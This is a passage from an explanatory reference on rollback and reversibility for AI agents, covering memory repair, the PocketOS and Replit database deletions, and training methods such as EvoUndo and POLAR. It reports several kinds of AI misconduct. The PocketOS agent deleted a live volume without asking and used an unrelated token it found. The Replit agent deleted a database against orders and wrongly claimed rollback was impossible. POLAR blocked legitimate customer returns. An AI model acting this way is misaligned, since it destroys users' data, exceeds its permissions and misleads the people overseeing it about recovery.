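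A four-turn writer also cannot produce memories that combine facts from distant conversations. If a customer mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a dessert recipe in May, no single window contains both. The agent can still combine the two memories when it answers, but if it saves its conclusion, the new memory depends on everything the agent read to reach that conclusion. Small contexts are therefore best suited to recording individual facts, while profiles and project summaries will usually have many sources.

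Rebuilding lost memories can recover most of what a wide undo destroys. With the larger model, forgetting 1 percent of turns cut the session writer's answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. The model then spent 19 minutes rewriting the lost memories from the remaining turns, and the score rose to 27.9. MemTX's quarantine also allows this kind of repair.

In existing software, a single message can affect many memories by default. The memory program mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. When Ameur and colleagues applied their rule to mem0 and had it forget two of six messages, only one of 11 memories remained.

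A system can also guess which sources influenced a memory. Ameur and colleagues tried counting only the three items in the context most similar to each memory as its sources. To forget 35 planted secrets, this method erased 56 items instead of 526, but it left the subject of three secrets readable. Repairing errors with similar guesses would save more good work but sometimes miss a contaminated memory.

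### When nobody recorded the source

All of these methods depend on a record of where each memory came from, and Li and colleagues found a simple way that record can be lost. In one group of their harder tasks, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. MemTX can block this if the agent declares the private memory as a source. But the agents didn't declare it, and every system failed all of these tasks with every model.

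Recording the whole context would probably have caught the copying, because it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its sources. Adding this to mem0 took Ameur and colleagues about 140 lines of code. But the record could miss some of what enters the context, for example if the agent opens a memory file through some other tool.

Memory systems also discard sources when they condense old notes. *Always-On Agents* warns that this removes the record that a later repair would need. It cites a test by Kwon (2026) in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than an empty memory, because the agent could no longer correct the conclusion.

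But keeping every source and old version can conflict with privacy. Qin and Lu's system deletes nothing, so it would still hold a message that a user wanted erased. An agent that can either correct a fact or forget it needs to determine which the user wants.

### How rarely memory systems offer rollback

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, covers 435 works on agents with lasting state. Only 27 of them offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving memories, 200 with writing them and 66 with forgetting. Rollback in those 27 can mean restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job or undoing an effect on the outside world. The survey describes its collection as a map of the field and not a full count, so the true share of works offering rollback could be higher or lower than 6 percent.

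None of the works it examined reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. Wang, Yu and colleagues measured both two months later. By October 2026, Chen, Feng and colleagues had reviewed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) and still found little evidence on repairing derived memories, or on what happens when an agent keeps learning after a repair. They note that a recovery has to cover every place from which the bad influence could return, whereas one successful path proves that an attack works. Wang, Yu and colleagues checked only one of those places when they repeated one question to a fresh agent.

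## The PocketOS deletion: restoring from an old backup

Repairing an agent's memory piece by piece requires a record of where each piece came from. Without a record of individual changes, people usually restore a *backup*, a copy of the data from an earlier moment. Restoring it undoes every change anyone has made since then.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The newest backup its founder could use was three months old.

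### The deletion and the recovery

The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives this sequence:

1. On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for testing.
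2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking, to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the database that the rental firms were using. Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.
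5. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they went too.

On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old backup, which got the firms working again but without any bookings or sign-ups from the previous three months. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data.

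On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the command and says the customer has all its data again.

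### Where the accounts differ

Crane, who created the credential the agent used, and Railway, which issued it, both say it was a Railway token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Later reports differ. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key. Lichtenberg (2026), apparently describing the same incident in Fortune, writes that the agent "gained elevated permissions", but the token already had the permissions it needed.

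Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose.

What happened to the backups is less clear. Crane thought they were gone because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Crane couldn't access either kind himself, and Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the company restored.

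When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also confessed to breaking a rule against destructive commands, although the rule it quoted mentions only Git commands. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, interviewed Crane about the incident. Its *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* warns that an agent's after-the-fact explanation may have no connection with what caused the action. It recommends relying on session logs instead, and Crane showed the interviewer the log from this session.

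### One deletion, three months undone

No later work had used the result of this deletion, so the only step to undo was the deletion itself, by restoring the volume and leaving everything else alone. Railway's dashboard already allowed this because it waited 48 hours before deleting a volume permanently, but requests sent through the API skipped the wait. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer who had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, asked for it back. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

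Crane had to restore the old backup because there was no way to reverse that one step. This undid three months of bookings by rental staff and drivers who had no part in the agent's task or session. How much was undone depended only on the date of the last surviving copy.

How much a backup undoes depends on how often someone makes one and how long they keep it. Railway's *Backups*, as it stood in February 2026, offers daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. Suppose a customer uses all three schedules and an agent corrupts some data but leaves the backups alone. The longer the error goes unnoticed, the older the newest clean backup will be:

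| Someone notices the error after | Newest type of clean backup left | Most work that a restore would undo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Daily | 3 days |
| 10 days | Weekly | 17 days |
| 40 days | Monthly | 70 days |

A daily backup that the agent couldn't access would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day, because people notice a missing database almost at once. A wrong price or date, however, could easily go unnoticed for 40 days.

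*Point-in-time recovery* removes the gap between the last backup and the error. The system archives a log of every change, and the user can restore the database to any moment the archive covers. Railway now offers this and stores the log separately from the volume. It suits a deletion well, because the user can go back to the second before it. Using it to fix a wrong price noticed after 40 days would still undo 40 days of everyone's work, assuming the log went back that far.

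A restore can also remove other recovery options. When a customer restores one of Railway's volume backups, Railway removes any newer backups but keeps the previous volume. The customer can review the change before applying it.

### Matching the database to records held elsewhere

Like the checkpoints in coding assistants, the restore did not change outside systems. Stripe, a payment processor, still had records of drivers' payments, and their bookings were still in calendars and confirmation emails. Rental firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months no longer had accounts in its database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

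The outside records were also the best evidence of what was missing. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms to rebuild their bookings from Stripe's payment histories, the calendars and the emails. This kind of work, called *reconciliation*, means comparing two sets of records and deciding what to do about each difference. With a backup from late January, some cases might look like this:

| In the restored database | Elsewhere | What to do |
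|---|---|---|
| No account for a firm that joined in March | Stripe bills it every month | Recreate the account and link it to the existing Stripe customer |
| No booking | A payment and a confirmation email from March | Enter the booking without charging the driver again |
| A booking made in January for a car in May | A refund in March | Cancel the booking without paying a second refund |
| No booking | No payment, because the driver pays on arrival | Search the calendar and emails, or ask the driver |

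An old backup brings back bookings that people have since cancelled, as in the third row, so staff need to look for these as well as for missing records. They also need a way to enter a booking without triggering the usual payment and email. A database from January may still show reminders and charges as due when the software dealt with them months ago. Automatic jobs could then repeat them, so it is safer to switch those jobs off before restoring.

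Stripe's record of a payment is accurate even if the firm paid for days when it couldn't use the service, and any refund for those days would be a compensating action.

Railway's recovery on the Monday would have created a second mismatch, between the recovered database, presumably complete up to Friday afternoon, and the one restored from the old backup, which the firms had been using since. Switching to the recovered version would lose any new bookings from the weekend, while keeping the restored one would leave out three months of data. The obvious solution is to start from the recovered version and add only the weekend's new bookings. Copying over the bookings that staff had re-entered from Stripe would create duplicates, because the recovered version would already include them. Abdelwahab doesn't describe how PocketOS combined the two.

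### Keeping recovery data out of reach

Whatever is needed to undo an action has to survive that action. The volume's backups didn't protect Crane because the request that deleted the data also took away his access to them. The copies that helped him were those the request couldn't affect: the old backup, Railway's own copy, and the records at Stripe and in people's inboxes.

A backup at another site is still at risk if the same token can delete it. A continuously updated copy doesn't help either, because it repeats the deletion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's systems, with no AI agent involved. Copies in other Google regions didn't prevent the loss, but the fund also had a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline,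 so customers whose only backups were at Railway probably couldn't have used them then.

Crane argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the limits have to be built into the tokens and the services that accept them. One way to check a set-up is to list every credential the agent could find, including those in unrelated files, and ask whether somebody holding all of them could destroy both the data and every copy of it. At PocketOS, one forgotten token was enough to delete the data and every backup that Crane could see.

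After the incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Someone who notices the same mistake within two days can reverse it in one step, but the delay doesn't help with damage inside a volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost a database's main group of tables to a single command asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume but not a valid command run inside an intact one. The customer had copied the damaged database's files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the data from the log of changes.

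Other customers therefore can't rely on a rescue like the one PocketOS received. When another user reported a deleted database in *Database Recovery*, Railway sent an automated reply that it doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions.

### Replit: a rollback wrongly called impossible

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had repeatedly told it to make no changes. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

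The agent was wrong. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", but his post refers to Replit's built-in rollback. Replit's documentation, which The Stack (2025) quoted at the time, already listed database changes among the things a rollback covers. Neon, which stored Replit's databases, typically kept up to seven days of their history, and the agent's command evidently hadn't erased it.

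Some headlines called the agent's claim a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered the simpler explanation that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documentation. Either way, an agent that has just made a mistake is a poor source on whether anyone can reverse it. Crane got a similar false impression from Railway's dashboard. Users in this position should check with the provider before they overwrite anything.

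Replit's rollback still undid a lot at once, because it returned the code, the database and the agent's conversation to the same checkpoint. At the time, an app's development and live versions shared one database, so undoing development work would also have removed anything live users had entered since the checkpoint. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes Lemkin's app as a demo, so he probably lost little this way.

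Replit has since separated its development and live databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read live data but can't change it, although its changes to the development database's structure reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Rolling back to a checkpoint now doesn't affect live data. A user who wants the code and the live data from the same moment has to restore each separately, and restoring the live database replaces everything in it.

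Replit also lets users view the live tables as they were at an earlier time without restoring them. A user who finds a few wrong rows can look up the old values and correct only those rows by hand, which keeps everyone else's later work.

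## Reinforcement learning agents trained to return to earlier states

PocketOS recovered its data because other people had kept copies. Some researchers have instead trained agents to return to earlier states themselves, or to avoid actions they can't reverse. They first did this to save labour, because a robot that knocks an object off the table can't keep practising until somebody picks it up.

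In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores each result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible.

### A second policy that learns the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task and receives the usual reward. The reset policy then tries to return everything to its starting state, and receives more reward the closer it gets.

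The reset policy also limits what the forward policy may do. The software learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward the reset policy can expect if the agent takes action a in state s. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this is roughly the probability of getting back. The software blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy whenever

Q(s, a) < Qₘᵢₙ,

where Qₘᵢₙ is a threshold that the researchers choose. Early in training, the agent stays near the start because it knows few routes back. It goes further as the reset policy improves.

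If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to restore the starting state, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset. They compared their agent with one that got a hard reset after every attempt. In a simulated task where an arm can push a puck out of its reach, their agent learned more slowly but eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. In another, where a running robot can go over a cliff, their agent needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more reward.

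In one small test, two goals gave equal rewards, but the agent could leave only one of them. The reset policy kept the agent away from the goal it couldn't leave. Similarly, an agent choosing between a refundable and a non-refundable ticket at the same price should prefer the refundable one.

The agent learns the estimate from experience, so it has to go over the cliff, or do something similar, before it can learn not to. The estimate also treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass. The reset policy always undoes the whole attempt, including the work that succeeded, which suits a robot that is practising but not an assistant whose user wants to keep the result.

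### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of later returning to the state before it. This is hard to calculate, so they trained a neural network on an easier task, predicting which of two observations from the same run came first. The network can learn that a broken vase always comes after a whole one, but if an agent wanders freely between two rooms, it can only guess which room came first.

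For each action, the method estimates the probability that the state before the action will also occur after it. The estimate is about 0.5 for a move the agent often reverses and near 0 for one it never reverses. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the estimate is at least half the agent's actual probability of returning under its current policy, so a very low estimate means the agent rarely returns.

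The software can either subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for actions that can't be undone or block those actions. In a grid where stepping on grass spoils it, an agent trained with blocking reached its goal without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly. Another agent, trained with the penalty, learned to solve all 1,000 test levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which one bad push can leave a box permanently stuck.

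The main weakness is that the network may learn the agent's habits instead of the rules of its environment. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, moving from the kitchen to the hall may look irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by training the network on agents whose behaviour keeps changing and is partly random.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out another problem. An object lying on the floor looks the same from one moment to the next, so the order of events can't show whether a robot could pick it up. The fall itself has a clear direction, so the method could warn the robot before the object falls, but it couldn't establish afterwards whether the robot was stuck.

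### Counting the states an agent can still reach

A penalty for making the start unreachable has no sense of scale. Once an agent has broken one vase, it can't return to the start, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing extra. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore measure how many states the agent has put out of reach:

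d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can always get to x and 0 if it never can. The software subtracts a multiple of d from the task reward.

Suppose a room has two vases, each whole or broken, so there are four possible states. The baseline is the state with both vases whole, and the agent can reach all four states from it.

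| Vases broken | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible and everyone's changes count against the agent under this baseline. At PocketOS, such an agent would have had a reason to block new bookings.

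Krakovna and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for differences between the current state and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With some versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then undid the rescue the user wanted, putting the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

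Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action avoided both problems in these small grids. But this baseline can remove the reason to clean up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. The paper recommends returning to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, although that baseline had led the earlier agent to put the vase back.

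The exact calculation also needs a simulator and has to cover every pair of states. A folder of 20 files, each either changed or unchanged, has about a million possible states and a trillion pairs.

### Learning to Undo

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combine a reversibility estimate with an actual rollback. Their software does three things after each move:

1. It notes the state the agent left and allows K further moves for a return. A return in time counts as y = 1, and a missed deadline as y = 0. The estimate for that move then changes slightly: Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy.
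2. It subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, so moves that the agent seldom reverses earn less.
3. It adds this reward to the best future reward it expects from the new state, which it discounts slightly. If the total is at or below three times Q(s, a), its earlier estimate for the move, the environment puts the agent back where it was.

(The values in these tests are mostly negative, so "three times" means three times as bad.)

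The researchers used two simple games. In *Cliff Walking*, the agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid, losing one point per move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff. At the start of training, when every Q is −1, an ordinary move is worth about −2, ignoring the small reversibility penalty. That is better than −3, so the move stands. A fall is worth about −101, so the environment reverses it.

In *Taxi*, the agent drives a passenger across a 5-by-5 grid. It loses 1 point per move and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and earns 20 for a delivery. The table shows per-game averages over 100,000 games.

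| Version | Cliff Walking: reward | Falls | Taxi: reward | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |

The full method reduced falls by 99.8 percent and illegal moves by 99.9 percent. Rewards improved by 55 and 66 percent and varied much less from game to game. All of the improvement came from the rollback, which scored slightly better alone than with the reversibility penalty. The penalty alone scored worse than ordinary learning.

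One likely reason is that Φ records whether the agent went back, not whether it could have. An agent that heads straight for its goal never goes back, so its good moves look irreversible. The best starting value for Φ also varied, from close to 0 in Cliff Walking to between 0.8 and 0.9 in Taxi, so a designer has to know beforehand how forgiving the environment is.

### Bad moves that no longer counted

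The agents with rollback did not attempt fewer bad moves. With the full method, the environment reversed 3.4 moves per game in Cliff Walking and 111.5 in Taxi, slightly more than the number of failures under ordinary learning. The number of moves per game hardly changed, staying at about 180 in Cliff Walking. The shortest safe route there takes 13 moves, so neither agent seems to have learned the game well.

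Almost all of the gain in reward comes from penalties that the rollback cancelled. Sorstkins and colleagues write that a rollback counts as a step, but their totals add up only if no points were deducted for the reversed moves. If each of the 111.5 reversed moves in Taxi had incurred the usual 10-point penalty for an illegal move, the reward would have been about −1,680, slightly worse than with ordinary learning.

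Neither kind of failure was irreversible. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, an agent that steps off the cliff returns to the start, and from there it can walk to any earlier square. The Farama Foundation's *Taxi* lists the 10-point penalty for illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, but these moves leave the taxi and the passenger where they were. Under Zhai and colleagues' four classes, the fall is reversible and the illegal move changes nothing that needs undoing.

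### Avoiding, returning and being returned

An agent may get out of trouble, or stay out of it, in three quite different ways:

| Ability | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding states it can't leave | A warning in time and another option | The agent that stays off the grass |
| Returning by itself | A route back that the agent can carry out | The reset policy in *Leave no Trace* |
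| Being returned by the environment | Software that can restore the earlier state | The rollback in *Learning to Undo* |

Good results with one of these don't imply good results with the others. Sorstkins and colleagues don't report testing an agent trained with rollback after switching the rollback off, so their results don't show that the agent learned to avoid cliffs or to climb back up. They acknowledge that real systems may have no such rollback.

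Shaik and Venkataraman tested agents in environments that were increasingly hard to leave. In one simulation, a force stronger than the agent's motors pulls it into a trap. As the trap grew, agents without outside resets, including those trained with *Leave no Trace* and *Learning to Undo*, got stuck more often, but agents that got regular resets did not. When the researchers weakened the force but left the trap the same size, none of the agents stayed stuck.

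Small risks add up over a long run. If each step has a probability ε of leading somewhere the agent can't leave, its chance of not being stuck after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With a risk of 0.1 percent per step, that chance is 37 percent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000.

An agent that learns to avoid the risk altogether does not need this calculation. One agent that planned with a learned model of its environment got stuck in a trap during training, but eventually found a way to cross it at speed. *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* (2025) also reports fewer manual resets than earlier methods, using an agent that recognises irreversible states by how it behaves in them.

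A warning doesn't help if the agent can't act on it. In another simulation, a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. Given one case in which the cube was lost and one in which it wasn't, the warning system could tell them apart about 98 percent of the time at a high level of difficulty. The cube still fell in 95 percent of runs, with or without the safety system, because the arm couldn't reach around to stop it. Shaik and Venkataraman suggest that the system call for human help in such cases.

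### Undoing one task among several

The rollback in *Learning to Undo* always reverses the agent's latest move, so no later step depends on it. Nobody else has changed the grid either. The mistake also shows in the score immediately, whereas the conference organiser noticed the wrong date only after two more tasks were complete.

By then, no earlier state was the right one to return to, because the organiser wanted to remove the date but keep the phone number corrected after it. Even an agent that can return perfectly to any state it has visited couldn't go back to that combination, which had never existed.

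Relative reachability comes closer, because it also counts states that the agent has never visited. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues treat a return to the start as one of many tasks that a user might request next, and reward the agent for keeping those tasks possible. "Cancel the hall but keep the biography" could be one of them. But their method gives every possible state equal weight. A user would request hardly any of the states a mailbox and a folder could be in, so someone would have to specify which kinds of undo are likely to matter.

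## Training language-model agents to leave work that can be undone

Users of a language-model agent are most likely to want to reverse one earlier change and keep what came after it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to show that it can reverse a change before the change becomes permanent. The changes are to the agent's own *harness*, the software around the model that holds its instructions, tools and settings.

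### What counts as proof in EvoUndo

Suppose an agent raises a time limit in its harness from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the harness contains only the 60, so nobody can work out the old value from it. Each change therefore needs a program that saves the old values, a recovery program that puts them back, and a list of everything the change affects. EvoUndo tests these with a round trip:

1. The first program saves what it needs from the starting state.
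2. The change runs.
3. The recovery program runs, using the saved values and a receipt for anything the change created, such as a network connection.
4. The software compares the result with the starting state.

EvoUndo repeats the trip from many starting states because a recovery that works from one can fail from another. For example, if the time limit didn't exist before the change, the right recovery is to delete it, and a program that always writes 30 would get this wrong. In the main experiment, a recovery had to work from all 10 states used for feedback and from at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden sets, one of which was deliberately unusual. This test is demanding, but passing it doesn't prove that a recovery works from every state.

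The software also checks for effects that the agent left off its list. In a separate test, Sah and colleagues removed at least one real effect from each of 300 lists, and EvoUndo detected an omission in every one. It can only detect effects in the parts of the harness it models, which exclude outside services.

### The recovery language and the results

A recovery program may use only the operations in its *recovery language*. The basic language can restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules that route requests to models. The extended language can also restore files, network connections, event listeners and the order of processing steps, and it can combine several repairs in a fixed sequence.

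gpt-oss-120b wrote one change for each of 600 tasks. Of these, 478 did what the task required, but 197 of those failed the recovery test. Sah and colleagues kept those 197 changes as they were and gave the model up to four attempts at a better recovery. They varied the language and the feedback. Coarse feedback named the part of the harness at fault, while detailed feedback listed the exact differences that remained. They also ran 96 of the tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the percentage of changes that became recoverable.

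| Language and feedback | gpt-oss-120b, all 197 | gpt-oss-120b, 96 tasks | Qwen3.8-27B, same 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, coarse | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Basic, detailed | 19.3 | 39.6 | 27.1 |
| Extended, coarse | 91.4 | 88.5 | 55.2 |
| Extended, detailed | 84.8 | 83.3 | 66.7 |

The language mattered most. A fixed program with access to the true starting states could repair only 48 of the 197 changes using the basic language, but 191 using the extended one. A model can't restore the order of processing steps without an operation that does so, just as a booking agent can't cancel a flight without a cancellation tool. Detailed feedback helped both models with the basic language, but with the extended one it lowered gpt-oss-120b's rate, though not Qwen's. The two models produced their output under different rules, so the comparison between them is rough.

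These rates may be slightly too high, because the models received a summary of their results on the hidden states between attempts. Sah and colleagues withheld that summary in a later test on 300 new tasks. When recoveries had to work from only two feedback states, 179 passed, but 30 of those then failed on the hidden states. When they had to work from 20 feedback states, 105 passed and none of those failed on the hidden states, but the stricter test rejected 47 recoveries that would have met the hidden standard.

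Both models worked from prompts alone, with no further training. They also could not choose a change that was easier to reverse, because the researchers fixed the change first. Sah and colleagues leave that to future work.

One test covered the kind of undo that matters when an error spans several tasks. After two successive changes to the harness, the software had to undo only the first.

| Method | Second change elsewhere, successes out of 300 | Second change in the same part, successes out of 300 |
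|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole harness | 0 | 0 |
| Restore only what the first change touched | 300 | 159 |
| EvoUndo's recovery program | 243 | 131 |

Saving and restoring the values a change affected worked better than running recovery programs written by the model, and EvoUndo was never the only method to get a task right. When ordinary software can save and restore the affected values, there is little reason to ask a model for a recovery program. Both methods performed poorly when the two changes were in the same part of the harness, as when two tasks edit one notes file.

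### Rollback used to make training data

Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation*, use rollback in training for a different purpose, which is to collect examples for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. In their method, SRC, a student model carries out tasks in web applications and desktop programs. After every three actions, a stronger teacher model reviews what the student did. If an action was harmful, the software resets the environment, replays the actions before it, and has the teacher supply a better action. The student later trains on these corrections and on complete runs that passed an automatic check.

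On the main benchmark, WebArena-Infinity, this produced 9,183 examples, of which 14.2 percent came from the teacher's corrections. The trained student completed 35.0 percent of tasks, compared with 25.3 percent after training only on expert demonstrations and 15.8 percent before either kind of training. On two other benchmarks, it beat training only on expert demonstrations by 3.5 and 12.9 points. The student worked without the teacher or rollback in these tests, so it had learned to do the tasks better on its own.

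It had not necessarily learned to leave work that someone could undo, because SRC selects runs for success and efficiency. One of SRC's rules comes closer, requiring the teacher to reject a step that needlessly alters something already correct, even if a later step restores it. *SPROUT* (2026) also uses saved states in training, resuming earlier attempts at software engineering tasks from intermediate points to explore other continuations.

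### Branching from Shepherd's record

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents software that records every model call, tool call and environment change in a history like Git's. The software labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and can restore an agent's files and context together.

The researchers used Shepherd to improve GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and every action in an attempt gets credit according to how that attempt's result compares with the others. GRPO can therefore penalize a good early action for a later mistake. In the Shepherd version, a second agent picks a point in an attempt, and the model tries four more continuations from there. All five share the same beginning, so comparing their results gives a better measure of the actions after the branch. The table shows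 the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.1 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 30.3 | 33.8 | 37.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, this doubles the gains from GRPO. That is about right for Nemotron (3.5 points versus 6.9) but not for Qwen (8.1 versus 13.3).

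The reward was again task success and did not use the reversibility labels. Shepherd would still be useful for training agents to leave work that can be undone, because a trainer needs to know what each action changed and needs a fast way to try undoing it. Creating a branch took about 0.14 seconds, even with a 5.8-gigabyte environment.

### Training models to make smaller edits

The closest existing training concerns the size of code edits. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small bugs into working Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. Many models changed far more than necessary. In one case that needed only a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

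Telling models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale where 0 means no more editing than the known repair. Fine-tuning on examples taught a model to repair the kinds of bugs it had seen, but this carried over poorly to other kinds. A model trained with reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar kinds of bugs, passing the tests 78.2 percent of the time with an average excess of 0.050.

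In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that multiplies two scores, one for keeping the edit small and one for producing code that builds and passes its tests, so a tiny edit that doesn't work and a working edit that rewrites everything both earn little. This halved the size of Olmo3 7B's edits. Its edits to four other models' code also passed more often, but its edits to its own code did not.

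*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) objects that measures based on a reference repair treat every difference from it as unnecessary, even though other repairs can also be good. Zhu and colleagues had people check 100 repairs whose edits went well beyond the reference. Of the clear cases, 82.3 percent contained unneeded edits, and the rest were valid alternatives.

Small edits are generally easier to reverse, but one Git commit can mix two unrelated one-line fixes, and a single change can span several files. In the project histories that Lin and colleagues collected, 59.5 percent of Git commits touched at least two files, and 35.4 percent of the runs included a file with edits from different commits. An agent has to keep related edits together across files and unrelated ones apart within a file, and rewarding it for small edits doesn't train it to do either.

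### POLAR: looking for an inverse before each call

Software can also prevent some hard-to-undo actions without changing the model. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts a check between an agent and its tools. Before each call that would change something, the check uses a handwritten table of which tools can reverse which. A call with an exact inverse scores up to 1, one that can be cancelled for a fee scores somewhat less, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

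Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on the airline, shop and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The average score for completing tasks rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. But gpt-oss-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, although customers often have good reason to ask for either.

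The gains may also have little to do with finding inverses. Kang and colleagues tested a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline table contained none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 points with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.080 for the full version. An agent that makes many bad bookings can improve by making fewer bookings overall.

POLAR never runs the inverses it finds, whereas EvoUndo accepts a recovery only after running it. POLAR is easier to add to an existing agent, but somebody has to write a table for each new set of tools, and a mistake in the table can let through an irreversible action.

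### A possible training signal

The following score combines parts of these methods. It is this reference's own construction and is untested.

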